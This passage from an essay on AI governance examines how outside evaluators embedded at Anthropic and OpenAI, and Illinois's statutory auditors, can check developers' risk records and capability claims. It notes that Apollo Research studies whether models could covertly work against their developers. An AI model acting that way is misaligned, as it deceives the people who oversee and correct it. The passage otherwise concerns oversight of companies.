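Someone outside the company still has to read those records. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, including the nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report.

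OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. One of the four, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, so it might not notice if OpenAI misapplied a capability threshold.

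The companies choose their evaluators, which weakens the arrangement. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Evaluators' access also depends on staff who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two employees dismissed by OpenAI believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, the dismissals may make former colleagues more reluctant to mention doubts about a test.

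Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He is surely right about the company as a whole, but a developer makes only a handful of threshold determinations a year, and six people could read the full record of each. An evaluator with limited time should start with those records.

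Illinois's auditors will have a firmer legal position. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make their fee depend on the result. They can see unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Their report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and the reason for it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. A draft of California's SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law has none. A yearly audit may arrive months after a release, so it cannot replace an evaluator who countersigns overrides as they happen.

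Even a good audit relies partly on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. In their scheme, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

An evaluator can still catch a large understatement by repeating part of the test. Suppose a developer reports 58 per cent, but the model would complete 75 per cent of the tasks with proper elicitation. If the evaluator draws 50 tasks at random and does the elicitation herself, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the model will score 58 per cent or lower, so she will almost certainly see a higher score than the developer reported. But 50 tasks are too few to reliably tell 58 per cent from 62. For a result that close to the threshold, she would have to watch the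 original test or run a much larger one of her own.
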